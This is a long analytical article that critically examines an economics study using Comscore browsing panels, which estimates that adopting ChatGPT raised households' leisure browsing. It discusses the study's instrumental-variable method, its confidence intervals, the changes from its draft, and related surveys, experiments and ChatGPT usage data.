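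Pew's income gap of 25 points is much larger than the study's 7.0, but that doesn't mean the gap has grown. Pew's figures include use at work, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for their jobs. If well-paid jobs involve more chatbot use, work use widens Pew's gap regardless of what people do at home. Pew also uses different income groups from the study and counts individuals' use on all their devices.

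The similar income ratios in the two sources don't show that the gap between high and low incomes was stable. The ratio was 1.5 in the household data for late 2024 and 1.6 in Pew's survey for early 2026, but the sources can differ widely even within a year. The study's ratio between the youngest and oldest groups was 2.3 in late 2024, while Pew's ratio for chatbot use that summer was 4.6. Pew's narrower age bands don't explain the difference, because the ratio was only 2.1 in the study's first version, which compared household heads aged 18 to 24 with those over 65. The difference between the sources in 2024 is larger than the change in Pew's ratio between 2024 and 2026.

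The age gap has narrowed since 2024 as a ratio but stayed about the same in percentage points. Pew's published comparison with 2024 covers only age, so it is unclear whether the income gap moved in the same direction.

*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, analysed the answers of 7,209 adults in the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. AI use rose strongly with income and education and fell with age. Among people who used AI, however, income made little difference to how many things they used it for, while age and education still mattered.

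This suggests that income mainly affects whether people start, while age also affects how much they do afterwards, which fits Pew's finding that a smaller share of older users use chatbots daily. But people who use AI for the same number of things may not benefit equally. According to AEI's *Who benefits from AI*, 53% of AI users earning more than $150,000 told the Census Bureau that it makes them more productive, compared with 30% of those earning under $25,000. The question covered both work and daily life, so the answers don't show how much of that difference comes from gains at home and how much from gains in better-paid jobs.

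Paid use could be even more unequal, since a subscription costs the same at every income. Neither the household study's adoption rates nor Pew's figures separate subscribers from free users.

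## How the study estimated the effect of adopting ChatGPT

Some households adopted ChatGPT because of a recent change in their lives. Suppose a father loses his job in 2023. He starts using ChatGPT for his job applications and, because he is home all day, also watches more videos on the family laptop. The layoff causes the household to adopt ChatGPT and browse more at the same time.

### Adopters against non-adopters

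In an appendix, Blank and colleagues directly compare how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households that adopted ChatGPT and in those that did not. They compare households whose heads were in the same age group, income group and metro area.

| Browsing time | Adopters' growth relative to similar non-adopters |
|---|---|
| All sites | +66% |
| Leisure | +48% |
| Productive | +71% |
| Mixed-use | +50% |

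On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is 0.392 for leisure time and 0.539 for productive time. Adopters' productive time therefore grew more than their leisure time, the reverse of the study's headline result. The estimates are fairly precise, with a 95% interval of 60% to 84% for the increase in productive time. If these were the effects of ChatGPT, it would have led people to spend more time on chores as well as leisure.

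Layoffs and new courses could account for some of this. So could changes in how much a household uses its laptop. A household that does more on its laptop is more likely to visit any given site from it, including ChatGPT. For example, a family that moved most of its browsing to a new tablet would show a fall in every category and no ChatGPT visit. This would make adopters' browsing look higher in every category, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

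The November 2025 draft contains two more reasons for distrust. Blank and colleagues found that adopters spent a growing share of their time on sites that ChatGPT would be expected to replace. They also found that adopters' browsing had begun to diverge from other households' before ChatGPT came out, so at least part of the difference has another cause.

### Exposure in place of adoption

The main estimates therefore use exposure as an instrument for adoption. Exposure depends only on browsing in 2021, so the father's layoff in 2023 can't have raised it. Exposure does predict adoption. By late 2024, 20% of households in the most exposed third had used ChatGPT, compared with 12% in the least exposed third. If exposure is related to later changes in browsing only through adoption, any difference in those changes between more and less exposed households must come from the additional adopters.

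That condition is hard to meet, so the economists narrow the comparison to make it more believable. They look at how each household changed from 2022 to 2024, so a household that has always watched a lot of videos doesn't distort the result. They chose 2024 because households used ChatGPT very little in 2023. They also compare only households in the same age group, income group and metro area. Six age groups, eight income groups and about 210 metro areas make about 10,000 combinations for 42,886 households, an average of about four households each. Combinations in large cities have many more. In a small metro area, a household may be the only one in its age and income group, and it then adds nothing to the estimate because there is no other household to compare it with.

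The last adjustment is for the kinds of site people used. The economists calculate what a household's exposure would have been if every site had the average exposure of its category (education, shopping, news and so on), and hold this predicted figure constant. Suppose two families each spent 30 hours on education sites in 2021. One spent them on the flashcard site Quizlet, which scores 5 out of 5 for replaceability. The other spent them on the course platform Canvas, whose site scores 3 and so adds nothing to exposure. Both families have the same predicted exposure, but the Quizlet family's actual exposure is higher, and the study relies on differences of this kind.

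A household that used Quizlet and one that used Canvas would more plausibly have changed in the same way after 2022 than a household with a student and one without. The adjustment is imperfect, because it seems to use only predicted exposure and not the time spent in each category. A household with a student and one with a job-seeker can still count as alike if their predicted exposure is the same.

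### Working the estimate by hand

To estimate the effect of adopting ChatGPT, the economists divided the difference in leisure browsing growth between more and less exposed households by the difference in their adoption rates. They measured exposure in logarithms, so one unit more means that exposure is about 2.7 times as high, for example 11% instead of 4%. A household with one unit more exposure was 1.9 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and its leisure browsing grew by 2.9 log points (about 2.9%) more between 2022 and 2024.

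Imagine two groups of 1,000 households that differ only by this one unit of exposure. The more exposed group has 19 more adopters. Its leisure browsing grew by an average of 2.9 log points more, which comes to 2,900 log points over the whole group. If the 19 additional adopters account for all of this, each one's leisure browsing must have grown by about 153 log points:

Effect of adoption = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

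The estimate from unrounded numbers is 1.512, or 151 log points. The economists conclude that adoption multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5, which is *e* to the power 1.512.

In the direct comparison, adopters' leisure browsing grew by 48% more than other households'. The factor of 4.5 was not observed directly. It comes from dividing by 0.019, which is the same as multiplying by about 53. This kind of division is a normal part of the method, and in the gym example the multiplier was five. But with a multiplier of 53, an error that would be trivial in most studies has a large effect on this one.

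If leisure browsing in the more exposed group would have grown by an extra 1% over the two years even without ChatGPT (36 seconds a day for someone who spends an hour a day on leisure sites), the true effect of adoption would be (0.029 − 0.010) ÷ 0.019, or 1.0. Adoption would then have multiplied leisure browsing by 2.7 instead of 4.5. With an extra 2%, the factor would be 1.6, and with an extra 2.9%, ChatGPT would have had no effect on leisure browsing.

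Exposure is strongly linked to adoption. Economists measure the strength of this link with the first-stage F-statistic, which by a traditional rule of thumb should be at least 10. In this study it is 104. A strong link makes the ratio more stable, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that exposure affects browsing other than through adoption.

The factor of 4.5 also doesn't convert directly into hours. The economists average logarithms over households, so a household that goes from 2 minutes to 9 counts as much as one that goes from 100 hours to 450. If households with very little leisure browsing had the biggest proportional increases, the average number of extra hours could be small.

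### The main estimates

Blank and colleagues report a t-statistic with each estimate, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. For leisure time the t-statistic is 2.106, so the standard error is 1.512 ÷ 2.106, or 0.718. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range from 0.105 to 2.919. Converting from logarithms, adoption multiplied leisure browsing by somewhere between 1.1 and 18.5. The same calculation gives the other intervals:

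| Browsing time | Estimate in logs | Time multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | +1.243 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure | +1.512 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive | +0.011 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Mixed-use | −0.285 | 0.75 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

| Share of browsing time | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | +30.7 | +16 to +45 |
| Productive | −21.5 | −37 to −6 |
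| Mixed-use | −9.2 | −20 to +2 |

The data are compatible with increases in leisure browsing ranging from an unremarkable 10% to eighteenfold, which is hard to imagine for an ordinary household. The evidence for any increase is moderate, because the interval only just excludes no change.

The estimate for productive time matters just as much to the study's argument, and it is also very imprecise. The paper's abstract calls productive time "unchanged", and the estimate is almost exactly zero, but the interval includes a fall of more than 60% and a near tripling. So the economists failed to detect a change, which is much weaker than showing that there wasn't one.

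The estimates don't really support even Blank's cautious remark to Stanford University (2026) that adopters "don't seem to be spending their additional free time on developing new skills". Education sites' share of browsing rose by an estimated 5.3 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +13, so studying could have increased considerably or fallen slightly.

The estimates for shares are statistically stronger. The t-statistic for leisure's share is 4.1, about twice that for leisure time, and even the low end of the interval is a shift of 16 points. One likely reason is that changes in a household's overall laptop use don't by themselves affect shares. If a family buys a tablet and halves its laptop browsing in every category, the hours fall but the shares stay the same.

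All four results for browsing time from the direct comparison, including the 71% rise in productive time, lie inside the corresponding intervals above, so it could be right about any one category taken alone. But in the direct comparison, productive browsing's share rose by 1.1 points and leisure's fell slightly, and both changes are far outside the instrument's intervals. The instrument therefore gives fairly clear evidence that adopters' browsing shifted towards leisure, but much weaker evidence on whether they spent more or less time on chores.

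### Whether the estimates fit together

The estimate for total browsing is difficult to square with the others. Take a household that browses for 400 hours a year, with 60 hours on leisure sites, 220 on productive sites, 106 on mixed-use sites and the other 14 on things like advertising networks. This is close to the average split in 2021. Applying the study's estimates gives:

| | Before | After |
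|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 60 hours | 272 hours |
| Productive | 220 hours | 222 hours |
| Mixed-use | 106 hours | 80 hours |
| Other | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| Total | 400 hours | 588 hours |

Leisure's share of browsing time rises from 15% to 46%, and this 31-point increase is very close to the study's estimate of 30.7. Leisure grows by about four hours a week, which is a lot but not absurd. However, total browsing time grows by a factor of only 1.5, while the study's separate estimate is 3.5, which would mean 19 extra hours a week on the laptop. For the total to grow that much while leisure grew 4.5 times and everything else stayed flat, leisure would have had to be about 70% of the household's browsing initially.

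This is a reason to think that total browsing rose by much less than 3.5 times, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Averages of logarithms don't have to add up the way hours do, and some households do use their laptop mostly for leisure. The interval for the total also starts at 1.3, so it includes 1.5.

Another puzzle is that the leisure estimate is 1.512 with the instrument, nearly four times the 0.392 without it. Layoffs can't explain this gap, because a laid-off father has more time for videos as well as for job sites. Layoffs should therefore make the leisure estimate without the instrument too high, and correcting for them should lower it.

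The increase could be due to chance, since 0.392 is inside the interval. The two methods may also describe different households. The direct comparison covers all adopters, including those who visited ChatGPT only once, while the estimate from the instrument applies to households that adopted ChatGPT because their browsing suited it. These households may have benefited more from it, a point Blank and colleagues make when discussing why their efficiency estimate is so high. The estimate could also be biased, either because more exposed households also used ChatGPT more on their phones, which could double the estimate, or because exposure is related to leisure browsing for reasons unrelated to AI.

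### Other links between 2021 browsing and later leisure

Many of the most exposed households probably contained a student in 2021. A student who started high school in 2019 would normally have graduated in 2023, in the middle of the period the study compares. If the graduate stopped doing homework on the family laptop and a younger brother used it for games, the household's browsing would shift from productive sites to leisure sites even if nobody used ChatGPT. The pandemic raises a similar problem, because some schools were still teaching remotely in early 2021 and their pupils would have spent unusual amounts of time on online-course sites.

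The economists' first evidence against other explanations is that browsing changed in much the same way in more and less exposed households during the year before ChatGPT's release. They estimated the link between exposure and browsing separately for each quarter, starting with that year. The finding makes school reopening an unlikely explanation, because its effects should have appeared by 2022 at the latest. It is also evidence against graduation as the explanation. Students graduate every year, so if graduation drove the result, more exposed households should already have been shifting towards leisure in 2022.

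How reassuring this is depends on how small a drift the economists could have detected. In the main comparison, the estimated link between exposure and leisure browsing is 2.9 log points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 either way. If the margins for the earlier quarters are similar, the economists could have missed a drift nearly as large as the effect itself. Because the method multiplies errors by 53, readers would want evidence that any drift was well below 1%, and the data probably can't provide it.

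The second defence is the adjustment for site categories. If it had failed and graduation were driving the estimates, adoption should have appeared to reduce education's share of browsing. Instead, the estimate was a statistically insignificant rise of 5.3 points. This is probably the best evidence that graduation isn't driving the estimates, although the paper doesn't present it that way.

Children who grow older but stay in school are harder to rule out as an explanation. For example, a girl who practised vocabulary on Quizlet at 11 in 2021 would be 14 in 2024. She would still have homework, so her time on education sites would hold steady, but she would now also play games and watch streams on the laptop. Her household's productive browsing would stay flat while its leisure browsing rose, which is the pattern the study found. This would bias the estimate if families that used education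 sites ChatGPT could more easily replace tended to have children of that age. Quizlet's users, for instance, could plausibly be younger than Canvas's.

In the draft, Blank and colleagues compared households only with others of the same size, and households with children only with others that had children. For the March estimates, they dropped both restrictions and matched households on the age of the household head, income and metro area, so the Ohio family's comparison group can include a childless couple in their late forties. Matching on children again would leave many households without a counterpart, because few households share each combination of characteristics. Repeating the main estimates for childless households alone would be simpler, and a similar result would remove much of the worry about students and growing children.

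The third defence is that the leisure effect appears mainly in 2024, when ChatGPT use rose sharply. A drift caused by children growing up should have been more gradual. However, the effect's timing matches adoption less closely. In the draft's figures, the additional adoption among more exposed households had already reached about two thirds of its December 2024 level in December 2023. If adopting ChatGPT changes how people browse, much of the effect should have appeared in 2023. The economists could reply that people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 barely used it until 2024, and the near tripling of its share of browsing time supports this. Other AI tools also spread during 2024, so the timing can't separate ChatGPT's effect from theirs.

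### What changed from the draft

The draft used the same panel and the same basic idea, but its results for browsing time were very different:

| Estimated effect of adoption | Draft, 2023 | Draft, 2024 | March version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time multiplied by | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Leisure time multiplied by | 0.3 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Leisure share | +24 points | +30 points | +31 points |
| Education share | −90 points | −59 points | +5 points |
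| Search share | +47 points | +34 points | −18 points |

Blank and colleagues estimated in the draft that adoption reduced total browsing by 97% in 2023 and by about two thirds in 2024, though the 2024 estimate was not statistically significant. They wrote that the effect on overall browsing was not significant. That is true of 2024 alone, but their estimate for the two years together was a highly significant fall of 93%. Four months later, the estimated effect was a large increase.

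Some of the draft's estimates are impossible. One is that adoption lowered the share of time households spent on highly replaceable sites by 573 percentage points, but a share can't fall by more than 100. A 90-point fall in education's share is possible only for a household that had spent almost all its online time on education sites.

The choice of baseline year probably explains much of this. The draft measured exposure from July 2021 to June 2022, months that were also part of the "before" period in its comparison. If a woman looked for a job in the spring of 2022 and found one that summer, her time on the job site Indeed would have given her household a high exposure score and also raised its "before" browsing on replaceable sites. That browsing would then have fallen back to normal even without ChatGPT. The calculation would have attributed the whole fall to the few additional adopters,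 making the estimated effect of adoption many times larger than the fall itself.

In the March version, the economists measure exposure in calendar year 2021 and compare 2024 with 2022. This is an improvement because a temporary burst of job-hunting in 2021 has mostly ended by the time the comparison begins. They also added the adjustment for site categories, switched to the logarithm of exposure and relabelled many websites, including YouTube. The March version no longer contains the impossible numbers. But the economists made many changes at once and the paper doesn't report the steps in between, so it isn't clear which of them turned a fall in total browsing into a rise.

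Only the rise in leisure's share hardly changed between versions. It was 30.0 points in the draft for 2024 and 30.7 in the March version, where it has the highest t-statistic of the main estimates. The similarity is somewhat encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both versions use the same panel and the draft's instrument produced absurd estimates elsewhere. The draft also appears to have counted YouTube as leisure, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

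### A randomized comparison

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned each to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in how many people had just lost a job or had a child starting high school. Any later difference beyond chance comes from the assignment, and researchers don't need to divide by 0.019.

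Participants who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person, spent more time socializing and reported less loneliness than those who gave it up for a day. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, so most were not using it mainly for company.

Zhao and colleagues found that people socialized more when they gave up AI, whereas Stanford University's account of the household study suggested that AI frees up time that people spend with friends. Their result doesn't contradict the browsing estimates, since people who use AI could spend more time on leisure websites and less time with friends. It also concerns existing users over two weeks, while the household study is about people who took up ChatGPT over two years. An experiment that offered ChatGPT to randomly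 chosen non-users and recorded their browsing would test the household result much more directly.

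## What households were doing when they used ChatGPT

Leisure browsing could also have risen without any time saved on chores if people used ChatGPT mainly for fun and it made such browsing more enjoyable. Blank and colleagues therefore tried to find out what people were doing when they used it.

The researchers had no access to the conversations, and they argue that conversations alone would only partly show what households were doing. Their example is a request for a simple explanation of the Black-Scholes formula, which traders use to price options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price). The person asking could be a student before a finance exam, an analyst preparing for a client meeting or someone considering an investment of their own. A course page in the next tab would suggest the student, and a brokerage site would suggest the investor.

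### Half-hours with and without ChatGPT

The economists identified which of about 3.6 million half-hour intervals of browsing from 2022 to 2024 included a visit to ChatGPT. These made up about 0.2% of intervals in 2023 and 1.1% in 2024, or roughly 16,000 in all if the sample is spread evenly over the three years. The economists compared these intervals with ones from households that never used ChatGPT but had similar incomes and heads of similar age, and that were browsing on the same day of the week at the same time of day. Matching on day and time avoided comparing, for example, homework on a Sunday evening with shopping on a Tuesday morning.

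In the intervals with ChatGPT, 80.1% of browsing was on productive sites, 9.5% on mixed-use sites and 7.6% on leisure sites. Among the matched non-users, the productive share was about 55% (25.2 percentage points lower) and the leisure share about 21% (13.7 points higher). The productive category also covers tasks such as writing an essay or applying for a job, so it is broader than UCLA Anderson Review's description of the 80% as "seeking information, not fun".

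Google alone accounts for 16 of those 25 points, and the study counts all Google time as productive. But with Google left out, productive sites would still take up about 72% of the remaining browsing around ChatGPT, compared with 48% for non-users, assuming non-users spent 14% of their time on Google, as households did on average in 2021.

ChatGPT use seems to go with productive tasks in particular, rather than only with studious people or busy days. Future users already did slightly more productive browsing than other households before ChatGPT came out, and users did more of it on days when they used ChatGPT. But both differences were much smaller than the gap in the half-hours around a visit.

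Even adopters used ChatGPT in only a small part of their browsing. About 12% of households had tried it by mid-2024, so if it appeared in 1.1% of all intervals that year, it appeared in roughly one in eleven of the adopters' intervals. A large efficiency gain across all productive browsing would have to come from this small part. It could, because a task that used to fill two half-hour intervals and now takes five minutes takes up fewer intervals.

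### Schoolwork more than errands

The economists also listed the 30 sites whose share of browsing was furthest above the non-users' level around ChatGPT use, and the 30 furthest below it. These are some of them:

| More time around ChatGPT | Points | Less time around ChatGPT | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | +16 | YouTube | −5.0 |
| Instructure (the Canvas course platform) | +4.7 | Facebook | −1.7 |
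| Canva (graphic design) | +2.2 | Amazon | −1.1 |
| Quillbot (rewriting text) | +1.3 | Intuit (TurboTax) | −0.27 |
| Indeed (job search) | +0.45 | Wikipedia | −0.23 |

Sixteen of the 30 sites in the first group are for education. They include course platforms such as Blackboard and Schoology, textbook publishers such as Pearson and Cengage, and homework sites such as Quizlet and Chegg. The 16 sites together add about 9 points. The two job sites, Indeed and LinkedIn, add less than one point. Some of the time on Google, Quillbot and the grammar checker Grammarly was probably spent on schoolwork too.

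So "productive" use of ChatGPT on home computers meant coursework much more often than the tax returns and leaking taps mentioned in accounts of the study. Stanford gave TurboTax as an example of a site people visited around the time they used ChatGPT, but over the whole period its maker, Intuit, had a smaller share of that browsing than of non-users' browsing. So did Amazon, eBay and Walmart. These smaller shares don't show that people avoided ChatGPT for taxes or shopping, because shares must add up to 100%, and when Google and school sites take up 25 more points, most other sites lose some. Tax season is also short, so an average over the year could hide a burst of use in April.

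The averages probably also lean towards heavy users. If every half-hour of ChatGPT use counts equally, a student with 200 half-hours has 200 times the weight of someone who tried it once. The 80% therefore describes a typical half-hour of ChatGPT use better than it describes a typical household.

Wikipedia's gap of 0.23 percentage points is large relative to the site's share of browsing time, which was only about a quarter of 1% in 2021. This suggests that people hardly visited Wikipedia around their ChatGPT use. The economists think ChatGPT had replaced it, which is plausible because the site scores 5 out of 5 for replaceability.

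### What the surrounding sites miss

The method works only if people visit other sites for the same task at about the same time. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question, reads the answer and closes the laptop leaves no evidence of what the question was about. Other people do unrelated things at once, such as getting help with an essay while a football match plays in another tab. Blank and colleagues acknowledge both problems and expect them to affect the size of the gap but not its direction.

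People often seem to use ChatGPT without visiting other sites around the same time. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used later Comscore records, from October 2024 to July 2025, to examine browsing in the 15 minutes before and after each ChatGPT session. They found no browsing they could classify around 41% of sessions, excluding those surrounded by a mixture of sites or only miscellaneous ones. The true share with no other browsing is lower, because they classified only a few thousand sites and ignored search engines, which people visited within half an hour of 79% of ChatGPT sessions.

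These missing conversations may well be more playful than the rest, because homework usually involves a course platform or a textbook site, while asking for a joke, a bedtime story or advice about a friend requires only ChatGPT. If they are more playful, the 80% figure overstates how practical people's use was. The list of over-represented sites also includes a few that suggest leisure, such as the chat service Discord, in fifth place, and Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters.

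Survey answers also suggest that using ChatGPT for fun was not rare. In Pew's February 2024 survey, as many adults had used it for entertainment as for learning something new. The survey counted people rather than time and included use on phones, so it doesn't show how people divided their hours on a home computer.

Shi and colleagues' results support the main pattern. Compared with Google searches, ChatGPT sessions more often took place among visits to reference sites (by 9.0 points) and online tools (by 4.3 points), and less often among visits to news, games or adult sites. The study has no separate category for education, so the reference category probably includes many school sites.

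### What people typed into ChatGPT

OpenAI can see the conversations themselves, and its researchers used software to sort a large sample of messages by topic. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises the results for June 2025:

| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice | 29% |
| Seeking information | 24% |
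| Writing and editing | 24% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |

More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Tutoring alone made up about 10% of messages. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* quotes the researchers as finding that self-expression, which includes personal reflection and role-play, was a "relatively small" share.

This fits the browsing evidence reasonably well, since guidance and writing are mostly practical. But the topics don't match the study's division into production and leisure. Questions about a medicine and about a film star both count as seeking information, the topic that grew fastest, from 14% of messages to 24%.

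Schoolwork looks less dominant in the messages than in the browsing records. One reason may be that students do coursework on a computer, while people ask about recipes or symptoms on their phones. OpenAI's figures also leave out some students. They cover only consumer plans and so understate use in education and at work, according to the company's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

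*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) more clearly separates work, coursework and personal use in conversations from four other countries. Personal use made up 55% of conversations in Nigeria and Pakistan, 62% in India and 64% in Brazil. Work was about 20% in each country, which leaves between 16% and 25% for coursework. Health and wellness was a leading personal topic in all four countries, and the study of US households would count it as productive. Creative writing in Nigeria and self-reflection in Brazil were also common, but they are harder to count that way.

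*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* is the main counterexample. It puts self-expression at 16.7% of all conversations, and its figures imply a share of about two fifths among conversations unrelated to work. The conversations come from WildChat, a public research collection. Its users chose to share what they typed, so their conversations may not be typical, but the result does show how much the answer depends on whose conversations researchers read.

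Use has changed somewhat since the household data ended. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, guidance, writing and information were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026. But making and analysing images and other media, some of it surely for fun, had grown to 7.8% of messages after a new image generator came out in April.

### What people did less of after adopting

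If ChatGPT replaces some productive browsing, adopters should spend a smaller share of their time on the sites it replaces. Blank and colleagues estimated this for each of Comscore's site categories, using exposure as the instrument as in their main results:

| Site category | Change in share of browsing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −17.7 | −33 to −2 |
| News | −3.9 | −6 to −1 |
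| Games | +9.9 | +3 to +17 |
| Education | +5.3 | −3 to +13 |
| Job search | −2.2 | −6 to +1 |

The changes in search, news and games are statistically significant, and those in education and job search are not. The economists tested 14 categories, though, and only the news result would pass a strict correction for testing so many at once.

The news result is also the hardest to interpret. The paper lists news under leisure in its table but treats it in the text as a productive activity that ChatGPT replaced. If news is leisure, a fall in news reading does not show whether chores became quicker. ChatGPT was also a poor substitute for a news site during most of this period, because its search feature did not reach paying users until 31 October 2024.

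The economists argue that ChatGPT has little direct use in games, so the rise in games probably reflects free time. That is reasonable, although children growing older could also explain the rise.

The estimated fall of 17.7 percentage points in search's share of browsing time is too large to apply to an average household. Google and Bing together took up about 16% of browsing time in 2021, so most households could not have reduced their search use by that much. In the draft, the estimate was a rise. A fall near the small end of the interval is much more plausible, and studies that follow people week by week suggest one.

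*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,041 Comscore panel members who began using a chatbot regularly in 2022 or 2023 with people who started later. From about 20 weeks after adoption, the earlier adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 22%. Shi and colleagues used a similar method on later data and found a fall of 39% after 20 to 30 weeks. If time on search engines fell in proportion and total browsing stayed the same, search's share of browsing time would fall by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

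In both studies, searches rose for the first few weeks and then fell. Gholami and colleagues also found a short-lived rise, and suggested that chatbots can prompt people to search for more. People may also take up ChatGPT when they have a new project or are looking for a job, and use Google more for the same reason. If so, comparisons based on when people adopt ChatGPT would be less reliable.

To get around this, Shi and colleagues studied a change that users didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Compared with users of Google's Gemini, households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account used it more afterwards, but their conventional searches didn't change detectably overall. Among those who had searched less to begin with, searches fell by 36%. This measures the effect of adding web search to ChatGPT, not of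 ChatGPT itself, but it suggests that how much ChatGPT replaces conventional search varies a lot between households.

Padilla and colleagues found that searches phrased as questions fell by a third. Searches that just name a website, such as "reddit", fell by an estimated 30%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These numbers are weak evidence that people kept using Google to find websites while asking ChatGPT their questions, though that would make sense.

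Shi and colleagues also found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. This fits the idea that ChatGPT saves time by replacing visits to several websites with one answer, although some users who didn't visit another site may have simply given up.

The evidence on whether chatbots reduce visits to Wikipedia is mixed. Padilla and colleagues detected no change in visits after adoption, but their margin of error allows for anything from a fall of almost 90% to a rise of 70%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8% in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation blamed on generative AI and social media. Chatbots are only part of the cause, because Google now answers many questions itself. In March 2025, Pew found that people clicked on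 an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one.

Padilla and colleagues found a large fall in visits to education sites after adoption, while Blank and colleagues found a small and uncertain rise in education's share of browsing time. Padilla and colleagues counted page requests rather than minutes, and their data end a year earlier, which may explain some of the difference. They suggest that visits may have fallen because students finished assignments faster, but also because they took fewer practice quizzes and joined fewer class discussions. Skipping practice quizzes also saves time, but students who do so probably learn less.

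## How browsing time was converted into a productivity gain

The study found no fall in adopters' productive browsing. If a family spent 220 hours a year on productive sites before ChatGPT and 222 hours afterwards, it hasn't freed any time there to spend on something else. Yet accounts of the study usually say that ChatGPT saved people time, which they then spent on leisure. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, users did their chores more efficiently and so "had more free time". Blank told Stanford University that people who use ChatGPT have "more time to spend on things they enjoy".

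The extra leisure must then have come mostly from outside the browsing records. For the example household, with 400 hours of browsing a year at the start, the study's estimates imply 212 more hours of leisure browsing. A fall in mixed-use browsing could supply about 26 of those hours. The rest must come from offline activities, such as sleep, housework or paid work, or from time on phones, tablets and televisions. Some of these shifts would be real benefits, as when ChatGPT might plan a week's meals and save a family two trips to the supermarket. But a household gains no time by watching Netflix on the laptop instead of the television.

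Schubert addressed this puzzle in an email to UCLA Anderson Review, suggesting that after adoption "overall time spent online becomes more attractive". People who spend longer online normally do more chores there too, but productive browsing did not rise. He takes this as a sign that chores had become faster.

The study's efficiency gain comes from the gap between the time adopters actually spent on chores and the longer time the economists would have expected them to spend without any gain in efficiency. It is therefore not a measured fall in chore time, and it depends heavily on how the economists worked out the expected time.

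### A model of time online

Blank and colleagues adapted their model from *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020), which examined whether better video games had led young American men to work less. Men aged 21 to 30 spent 60% more time on recreational computing, including games, in 2014–17 than in 2004–07. They also had more leisure overall, so some of the increase would have happened even if games had stayed the same. Aguiar and colleagues estimated that part and attributed the rest to better technology.

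The study of young men used time diaries, which cover the whole day, so it could measure what they did less of. Recreational computing rose by 2.7 hours a week, while paid work fell by 1.8 hours and television and films by 1.6. The household study can't measure this because its records stop when people leave the laptop.

In the model, a household spends P hours on productive sites and L hours on leisure sites. It divides its time to make this sum as large as possible:

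(Aₚ × P)^(1 − 1/ηₚ) ÷ (1 − 1/ηₚ) + (Aₗ × L)^(1 − 1/ηₗ) ÷ (1 − 1/ηₗ)

P and L together can't exceed the household's total time online. Aₚ is how much an hour of productive browsing accomplishes, so it doubles if ChatGPT makes chores twice as fast. η (eta) measures how slowly an activity loses its value as the household does more of it. It is high if another hour of the activity is nearly as good as the last, and low for something like comparing insurance quotes, where a sixth quote adds little to the first five.

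The household has found the best division when one more minute is worth the same on either kind of site. Otherwise it would gain by moving a minute from one to the other. Taking logarithms of that condition gives the time it spends on productive sites:

ln P = (ηₚ − 1) × ln Aₚ − ηₚ × ln ω

Here ω (omega) is the value of another hour online. The equation for leisure has the same form. The first term shows what happens when chores get faster. An hour of chores now accomplishes more, which is a reason to do more of them, but the household also runs out of important chores sooner. Time on chores rises if ηₚ is above 1, because the first effect is stronger, and falls if ηₚ is below 1, because the second is. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the time stays the same, however large the gain in efficiency.

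The full version also includes weights for how much the household likes each activity. These multiply time the same way efficiency does, so a change in taste looks the same as a change in efficiency in records of time alone. The economists assume that adopting ChatGPT changes efficiency and that tastes stay the same.

The simplest version of the model holds total time online fixed. If ηₚ is below 1, faster chores then take less time, and the household spends the time saved on leisure. The estimates don't fit this version. The example household has 280 hours for productive and leisure sites together, so if leisure takes 272, only 8 are left for chores. The economists therefore let total time vary when they calculate the gain.

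However, Blank and colleagues don't model why a household would spend more time online. They left out the choice between leisure and paid work that Aguiar and colleagues included. Their derivation also implies that when ηₚ is below 1 and only chores get faster, another hour online becomes less valuable, because the household has already done the chores that mattered most. Taken alone, that is a reason to spend less time online, so it doesn't support Schubert's suggestion that time online becomes more attractive.

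### What people do online when it rains

To work out how much productive browsing to expect, the economists needed to know how people divide extra time online. They used rain, which keeps people online longer without giving them more chores. Comparing long and short spells of browsing would not have been enough, since someone may be online for longer because they have a tax return to finish.

Rain serves as an instrument here, as exposure does in the estimates of ChatGPT's effect. The economists calculated rainfall in each quarter for 206 metro areas and grouped households by age, income and area. They then estimated how each kind of browsing changes when rain raises total browsing:

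| Kind of browsing | Change when total browsing rises by 1% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | 0.931% | 0.87% to 0.99% |
| Mixed-use | 1.110% | 0.99% to 1.23% |
| Leisure | 1.374% | 1.20% to 1.54% |

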